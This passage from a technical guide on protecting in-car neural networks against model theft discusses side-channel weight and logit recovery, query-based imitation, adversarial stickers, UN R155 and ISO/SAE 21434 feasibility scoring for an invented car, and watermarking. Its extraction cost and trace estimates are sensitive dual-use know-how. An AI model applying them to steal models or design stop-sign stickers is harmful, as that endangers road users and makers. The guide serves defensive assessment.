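| Fidelity on 10,000 test photographs | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| Adversarial examples that also fooled the original | 95.8% | 96.7% |

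The transfer rates come from the abstract of Coqueret and colleagues' paper. Their detailed results range from 90.3% to 98.6%, depending on the network and how they designed the examples. By either set of figures, the copies were nearly as useful for reconnaissance as the originals.

MobileNetv1 is a convolutional network for phones and other small devices, and the full version has about 4 million weights. Coqueret and colleagues copied a shortened version. When they replaced the copy's last layer with the original's, its fidelity rose from 88.4% to 99.56%, so nearly all the disagreement between the two models came from that layer. They suggest that an attacker could close the gap by also measuring the logits, which would again require a copy of the device.

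These figures are less realistic than they look, because Coqueret and colleagues assumed that every on/off reading was correct. Finding one critical point takes about 40 readings, and a single error can spoil it. The share of correct critical points is therefore

0.859⁴⁰ = 0.2% with one trace per reading

0.999⁴⁰ = 96.1% with 13 traces per reading

They proposed ways to tolerate the remaining errors but didn't test them. The attack also needs many traces. If each of the 1.7 million weights requires one critical point, the attack needs about 69 million readings, or 895 million traces at 13 per reading. Collecting them at 30 frames a second would take almost a year, although an attacker could divide the work among several computers.

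Coqueret and colleagues also trained a copy of the shortened MobileNetv1 on the same inputs but with labels alone, and its fidelity was only 21.1%. But those inputs were random, and a thief with real photographs would do much better.

A stronger argument for combining measurement with mathematics is that the combination works on networks with pooling layers, which shrink an image by merging neighbouring values. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each group, so a neuron can switch without affecting the decision boundary. Coqueret and colleagues showed on a small network that this stops the label-only method of following bends from working. A maker still shouldn't count on pooling layers for protection, because this obstacle to label-only methods may not last. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) adapts the label-only approach to LeNet-5,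 a small convolutional network with max-pooling, by analysing each sliding window as a whole rather than each neuron separately.

### From a microcontroller to a car

Both attacks targeted a microcontroller, while a car usually runs its camera network on an accelerator that computes many neurons at once, so the neurons' signals overlap. Coqueret and colleagues leave such chips to future work. BarraCUDA and Kraken recovered weights from parallel hardware, so measurement is possible despite the overlap, but nobody has shown that it can still reveal whether a single neuron is on or off.

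The attack on the logits may carry over more easily. In many systems, the accelerator runs the large layers and passes the logits to an ordinary processor core, which picks the largest. If that core loads them one after another, it does much the same work as the microcontroller. An attacker would still have to find this moment in the trace. In both experiments, the researchers added a signal to mark the right moment, although they consider it easy to find without one.

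The need for a copy of the device is a bigger obstacle with a car than with a hobbyist's board. A thief can buy a second computer of the same type, but secure boot should stop it from running modified software. A development board with the same chip would solve this problem, if the chipmaker sells one. A thief who can defeat secure boot may be able to read the weights directly, with no need to measure the logits. The on/off attack doesn't require a copy of the device, but unlike the attack on the logits, it requires the attacker to know the architecture.

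The two attacks also need different inputs. To train a substitute model, a thief can measure the logits for ordinary photographs, but the chip has to process exactly the same image several times. This requires replacing the camera's signal, because changes in light and sensor noise would make a printed sign held in front of the camera produce a different image in each frame. The on/off attack starts from random inputs, which the thief has to adjust in much finer steps than a camera image allows, as in the attacks that use only labels.

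Numerical precision limits the on/off attack inside the network as well. With 32-bit numbers, the largest error in a recovered weight of the shortened MobileNetv1 grew from 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer, because errors in earlier layers carry into later ones. With 64-bit numbers, the largest error in the last hidden layer was only 0.00002. Coqueret and colleagues haven't tested the on/off attack on networks with 8-bit numbers, which are common in cars, and consider such a test the most important next step.

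A maker can't rely on either high or low numerical precision to prevent these attacks. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes recovering a 32-bit weight from a few hundred power traces, after training the attack on a device with known weights. The attack on the logits worked on an 8-bit network.

### What an assessor can check

An assessor who works with the maker can load test software and knows the true logits and weights, so these checks take much less effort than an attack:

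1. List every place where the logits exist, including the last layer's registers, any memory between the accelerator and the processor, and the search for the largest value. If an ordinary core reads them one by one, start measuring there. If they never leave the accelerator, expect a weaker signal and plan for more traces.

2. Feed the final step two sets of logits that give the same label, such as those of the clean and the dirty stop sign, and compare the traces with the t-test described earlier. A clear difference means the chip leaks more than the label. If there is none, any leak is too small to detect with that number of traces, and a more patient attacker might still find it.

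3. Train a model on traces from one unit and use it to recover logits from another. If it works only on the first unit, differences between units provide some protection, though an attacker could train on several. If it also works on the second, record the result for each class separately, because the signal in the 2023 experiment was about 15 times as strong for some logits as for others. Recovering only the largest logit reveals less than recovering all of them.

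4. Train three substitute models on the same images, one with labels, one with the recovered logits and one with the true logits. Compare their accuracy, their fidelity and how well their adversarial examples transfer. If the recovered logits are no more useful than labels, the leak adds little to the risk of imitation. If they are as useful as the true logits, withholding the scores doesn't protect the model from an owner who can make these measurements.

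5. Sort traces of the activation functions into two groups and check how often the result matches the neurons' true states. Raising that rate to the power of 40 gives a rough share of usable critical points, which is 67% for a rate of 99% and 1.5% for a rate of 90%. A high share is a serious warning for a small floating-point network. For a deep 8-bit network, it reveals a leak that nobody has yet shown how to turn into a copy.

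Both experiments used code compiled without optimisation, and a different compiler setting can change when and how often the processor loads each value. The assessor should therefore test the software that will ship in the car, and repeat the measurements when an update changes the code for the last layer or the activation functions.

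## Rate each route and decide what to fix first

After the inventory and the tests, a designer may have a long list of problems, such as a readable log, a leaking chip and a key that software can copy. Few makers can fix them all before the car ships. Rating how hard each route would be for a thief helps the designer decide which to close first.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

A carmaker needs approval under UN Regulation 155 to sell a new model in the EU and other markets that apply the regulation. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the consolidated text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), lists threats that every carmaker must consider, including "extraction of copyright or proprietary software from vehicle systems". The listed countermeasure is access control that protects the system's data and code.

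The list of threats doesn't name AI models. Classifying weights as numbers rather than software would do little to exempt them, because the countermeasure covers data as well as code and the maker must also assess "any other relevant risk". Separate entries cover debug ports left over from development and the theft of cryptographic keys. Another mentions "interfering radiations", but its countermeasure concerns data sent to or from the vehicle, so it probably doesn't cover a chip's own emissions. The maker should add those emissions to its assessment.

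The regulation requires countermeasures proportionate to the risk. If a listed countermeasure isn't sufficient, the maker must use a better one. Access control that stops a stranger but not the car's owner may not meet this requirement. The maker must test its measures before approval and report at least once a year that they still work. The approval authority also tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the maker rated high, so it is less likely to test for model theft if the maker rated that risk too low.

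Recent work on the rules has not addressed model theft directly. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists spring 2026 proposals on low-risk equipment, converted vehicles and companies that operate automated cars. A separate UN group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicles, with first results due in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group*. The draft includes a catalogue of risks, and Canada's comments on it that month dealt with bias, lack of resilience and the loss of learned abilities. None of these summaries mentions model theft, so for now a maker has to work from the rules' general wording.

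### Points for five factors

Regulation 155 doesn't prescribe a rating method, but it names ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, as an example of what assessors should know. The standard rates attack feasibility, which is how easily someone could carry out an attack. It allows three methods, and the most detailed one gives points for five factors. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, list the points:

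| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 week 0, 1 month 1, 6 months 4, 3 years 10, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke tools 9 |

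A higher total means better protection. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) defines elapsed time as the time needed both to find the weakness and to carry out the attack. The window of opportunity is the access the attacker has to the target. A car's owner has unlimited access and scores 0, while a stranger's limited access to the same car can add up to 10 points to the attack's difficulty rating.

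The rating measures how much effort an attack would take, not how probable it is, because attackers pick the path that takes the least effort, as the software vendor itemis explains in *Attack Feasibility*.

Risk also depends on impact, but the standard's impact ratings suit model theft poorly. They cover harm to road users in four areas: safety, money, operation of the car and privacy. Röttgermann and colleagues point out that the financial rating covers the road user's loss, not the company's. If a competitor copies a sign recogniser, the driver loses nothing, so an assessor could rate the impact as negligible however easy the theft is. Regulation 155 defines risk more broadly, as potential harm to an organisation or an individual, so the maker should add its own loss as a fifth area. The safety rating already covers reconnaissance, because a sticker that makes cars overlook stop signs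 could kill someone.

The points are unlikely to change soon. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the new edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. A supplement, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, should arrive earlier, although DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026) still listed it as a draft in July. The supplement introduces a "targeted attack feasibility", the rating that a maker expects once its protection is in place. According to GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025), this part is for information only. Setting the target before the tests is still useful, because it is then harder to adjust to the results.

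### One invented car, four routes

Consider a car with these properties:

- Its sign recogniser has one million weights in 20 convolutional layers, uses 16-bit floating-point numbers and distinguishes 43 signs.
- The dashboard shows only a symbol, and no channel that the owner can read carries scores.
- The storage chip is encrypted with a key unique to the car, and secure boot is switched on.
- The processor has no protection against voltage faults, and its own software can read the storage key.
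- The thief is a competitor who has bought the car and a few spare computers, can photograph road signs, knows the published architecture and has no help from inside the company.

Each route also requires some technical information that suppliers share only with their customers, so "knowledge" scores 3 throughout.

| Route | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
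| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation from labels | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High |
| Reading the stored file | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 17 | Medium |
| Measuring the chip | 19 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 34 | Very low |
| Exact recovery from labels | 19 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 34 | Very low |

To imitate the model, the thief puts the computer on a workbench, simulates the rest of the car and feeds in 45,000 photographs. At one photograph every five seconds, this takes 2.6 days. The table also includes three weeks for building the equipment and collecting the images. In the earlier experiments, a copy made this way came within about 4 percentage points of the original's accuracy.

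The rating for the stored file is based on the Berlin students' attack on Tesla's computer, which took several months and about 600 euros' worth of tools. It depends partly on judgement. If the thief needed confidential documents about the processor, the "knowledge" score would rise from 3 to 7 and the total to 21, changing the rating from medium to low. An assessor should record such doubts as a range, here 17 to 21, so that readers can see how firm the rating is.

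Exact recovery from labels gets the maximum score for time because nobody has done it on a convolutional network of this depth. The scale has no category for attacks that don't exist yet, so the rating of 34 is a placeholder that the maker should revisit when someone publishes a better method.

Measuring the chip needs the most explanation. The BarraCUDA team needed about six minutes of calculation per 16-bit weight. For one million weights, this gives

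1,000,000 × 6 minutes = 100,000 hours ≈ 11.4 years

on one machine, or 42 days on 100 machines. Recording and aligning the traces would add about 12 days. The time factor would then fall from 19 points to 4 and the total from 34 to 19, which is medium. A hundred machines aren't even necessary, because 25 would finish the whole job in just under six months and score the same 4 points. At the rental price implied by the ResNet-18 simulation described earlier, 100,000 hours would cost a little over $200,000, whether the thief rents 25 machines or 100.

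This calculation assumes that the thief can recover every layer as easily as the first, but in the earlier simulation with realistic noise, the attack recovered almost none of the second layer's weights. More machines can't extract information that the traces don't contain, so the table gives 19 points for time even to a thief with 100 machines. The maker should expect the medium rating if someone finds a way to recover the deeper layers.

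### How the order changes

Small changes to the design can make reading the stored file easier than imitation.

| Change to the example car | Route affected | New total | Cheapest route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | Imitation (11) |
| Unencrypted storage | Stored file | 7 | Stored file |
| One key for all cars, already published | Stored file | 3 | Stored file |
| Scores in a log the owner can read | Imitation | 11 | Imitation, with a somewhat better copy |

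If the model file is not encrypted, a proficient person with a chip reader and a public data sheet can copy it within a week. Copying then takes less effort than imitation and yields the original weights. Both routes are rated "high" because that grade covers all totals from 0 to 13 points, so the maker should compare the totals as well as the grades.

A shared key hardly helps the first person who breaks into the computer, and the route still rates 17 points for that thief. But if the thief publishes the key and anyone can download the encrypted update file, the next person needs no car or special equipment, only enough skill to use the file, so the total is 3. An assessor should therefore rate the route twice, once for the first theft and once for a person who starts with the published key.

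Including scores in the log does not change the sign recogniser's rating, because the thief already has suitable photographs and scores barely improved a copy's agreement with the original in the earlier traffic-sign test.

The log could matter much more for another network in the same car. Suppose that network processes images from an unusual heat sensor, and the thief has none. One attack mentioned earlier used 8 million artificial images. At one image every five seconds, this would take 463 days, which adds 10 points for time and brings the total to 20, so imitation is harder than reading the stored file. If the log records 30 answers a second, the same images take 3.1 days and the total falls to 11. This change comes entirely from the log's speed, so a log of bare labels would lower the rating just as much. Including scores in the log would only make the copy more accurate.

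### Why the cheapest route counts

A thief needs only one route to work. Masking the chip's calculations against a future attack on the deeper layers might keep that route at 34 points instead of letting it fall to 19, but imitating the model would still rate 11 points and reading the file 17. Adding or averaging the four totals would make the car look better protected even though theft was no harder.

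Within a single route, however, the thief has to complete every step. To read the file in the example car, they must defeat secure boot, find the key and decrypt the storage. The maker can therefore make the whole route harder by strengthening whichever step is cheapest to improve.

The comparison only makes sense between routes that serve the same aim. Imitation gives a competitor a working sign recogniser, but the copy doesn't reliably show where the original makes mistakes. Someone who wants the exact network has to get it from the file, from the chip or by calculating it from labels, so for that aim the protection is 17 points rather than 11.

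The maker of the example car can do little about imitation, because the symbol has to stay on the dashboard and anyone can photograph signs. *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems* (Pickford, Attale and colleagues, 2024) lists the standard's four options for any risk: reduce it, avoid it by removing the feature, share it, or accept it. Accepting the risk seems reasonable here, because a competitor could train a similar recogniser from public photographs anyway.

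The maker should spend first on protecting the stored file. Suppose it wants every route to the exact weights to score at least 20 points. If it adds the key slots and the restricted key described earlier, a single voltage fault may no longer be enough to reach them. If finding another way in took more than six months, the time factor would rise from 4 to 10 and the total to 23. That would meet the target, provided an outside team confirms the estimate by attacking the new design. Masking the chip can wait for the next hardware generation, unless someone recovers deeper layers before then.

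Withholding scores doesn't change any total in the first table, but it is often worth doing. Removing them from the dashboard or a diagnostic port takes almost no effort, and it protects against people who can't attack the hardware, which may include someone who rents the car for a weekend or obtains a batch of uploaded logs. Scores also make a copy somewhat more useful for designing stickers that cause one particular mistake. Once the maker has made the file hard to read, imitation may be the only practical route left, so the quality of the copy matters more.

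Removing scores is a bad trade if the vehicle drives worse when its fusion unit lacks them, or if investigators lose a record they need after a crash. It also shouldn't delay encrypting the storage, because a thief with the model file can compute as many scores as they like.

### Limit the damage after a theft

No measure can take back a copied file, but some reduce what the thief gains from it. Separate keys let the maker cut off a car whose key a thief has published. But if the thief publishes the decrypted weights instead, the maker can't tell from them which car they came from.

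A maker could make them traceable by giving each car a slightly different network. Take the example network, which is 2 megabytes in size, and divide it into 20 parts. The maker prepares two versions of each part that differ only in the last bit of a few weights, and encrypts each version with its own key. Every car downloads the same 4-megabyte file but receives only 20 of the 40 keys, one for each part. There are

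2²⁰ = 1,048,576

combinations, enough to identify each of a million cars. The differences have to be too small to affect how the car reads signs, since nobody can road-test a million combinations. They are also fragile. A thief who opens two cars can compare the networks and find many of the altered weights, and rounding all the weights to 8 bits would probably erase the marks.

Replacing the model by update offers limited protection. A competitor still has the old version, and a thief who has already worked out how to open the computer can probably extract the new one within days. Stickers designed for the old network might not fool the new one, but adversarial examples often work across networks, as they did in the earlier traffic-sign tests. The maker should therefore test the replacement against known sticker designs before releasing it.

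An update may also need approval. Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to notify the authority of changes that affect a vehicle's cybersecurity performance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2023 draft UN resolution recommended that AI updates not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. Preparing for this before a theft saves time, and Dede and colleagues recommend that carmakers write and practise response plans for attacks on AI.

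### Marks that help to prove copying

A watermark is a hidden feature that the owner can look for in a suspected copy. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) classes watermarking as a defence that detects theft but doesn't prevent it.

A common way to detect a copied network is to train the original to give secret wrong answers to a few unusual images. Suppose the maker teaches its recogniser a random label for each of ten abstract patterns. An unrelated network choosing at random among 43 classes would match six or more of the ten about once in 30 million tries. If the network in a rival's car matches that many, it was probably derived from the maker's. The test works even if the rival's network shows only hard labels, but the maker has to show it the patterns and read its answers.

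The patterns must not resemble anything on a road. If a pattern worked as a sticker that made the model read any sign as "yield", anyone who discovered it could easily attack the maker's own cars.

These marks survive well if the thief copies the file and uses it unchanged, but they are less dependable if the thief trains a substitute. The thief sends road signs rather than the secret patterns, so the substitute may never learn the planted answers. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues trained the network to process marked and ordinary images in similar ways, so that a thief who copies its normal behaviour tends to copy the mark too. On small image and speech datasets, they could claim ownership with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries, and the marked models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average.

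In a broader test in 2022, Nils Lukas and colleagues tried many removal methods on image-classifier watermarks that their inventors had claimed were robust. None of the watermarks withstood all the attacks. The tests assumed a thief who knew a watermark might exist and had an incentive to remove it, and a carmaker should expect the same. A watermark may therefore expose a careless thief, but its absence doesn't show that a competitor developed its model independently.

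The original model's natural mistakes can also be evidence of copying. An unchanged copy repeats all of them, while a substitute model usually repeats far fewer. Independently trained networks also share some mistakes, especially on difficult photographs, so the maker should run the same images through several unrelated models for comparison. It should also record its marks and test images with a third party before the car goes on sale. Otherwise a competitor can argue that the maker picked the images afterwards to fit its accusation.

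### Common mistakes in an assessment

Published ratings show how easily a factor can be misjudged. Pickford and colleagues gave an electromagnetic fault attack on a car's control unit 31 points, a very low feasibility, although they had selected only attacks that someone had already demonstrated. Ten of those points were for a difficult window of opportunity. This factor would score 0 for an owner with the unit on a workbench, which would lower the total to 21. If the attack also needed only specialised equipment instead of bespoke equipment, the total would fall to 18, a medium feasibility.

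They also describe elapsed time as the time since someone published the attack, which is not its usual meaning. By that definition, an attack would seem to get harder every year, even though its tools usually get cheaper.

The choice of rating method also matters. ISO/SAE 21434 permits a simpler method that considers only how close the attacker has to be. It gives the lowest feasibility to every attack that needs physical contact, even reading an unencrypted chip. That may suit a remote attack on a stranger's car, but it is useless for rating attacks by an owner, who already has physical access.

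Some companies use HEAVENS, an older method that leaves out time. Röttgermann and colleagues compared it with the five-factor method for all 256 combinations of the other four factors. The two methods gave the same grade in 189 cases and never differed by more than one grade. However, the researchers calculated time from the other four factors, so the comparison can't show what happens when time varies independently. In the example car, HEAVENS would rate measuring the chip as medium whether the calculation takes 42 days or 11.4 years.

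A reviewer can find many mistakes from the documents alone:

| Mistake | How it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Treating the owner as an outsider | "Window of opportunity" scores 4 or 10 for a thief who has bought the car |
| Rating all routes together | The report has one entry called "model extraction" with one total |
| Crediting a measure to the wrong route | "No confidence scores" appears as protection for the stored file |
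| Checking for encryption but not for the key | The report names the cipher but not where the key is while the car runs |
| Ignoring parallel work | Elapsed time is in years, with no number of machines |
| Treating an estimate as a demonstrated attack | The report gives 42 days for a full copy without assuming that every layer is recoverable |
| Leaving out the maker's loss | Easy theft of an expensive model comes out as a negligible risk |
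| Testing a different car | The software version in the test report isn't the one customers have |
| Never updating the rating | The newest attack in the report is older than the car's latest chip |

Regulation 155 requires makers to keep the risk assessment current. For model theft, the maker should reopen it whenever it changes the chip, the keys or the logged data, and whenever someone publishes an attack that invalidates one of the assumptions. This is easier if the report lists next to each total the assumption that would change it if proved wrong. For the example car, the maker would note that the total for measuring the chip falls from 34 points to 19 if someone recovers the deeper layers of a trained network.
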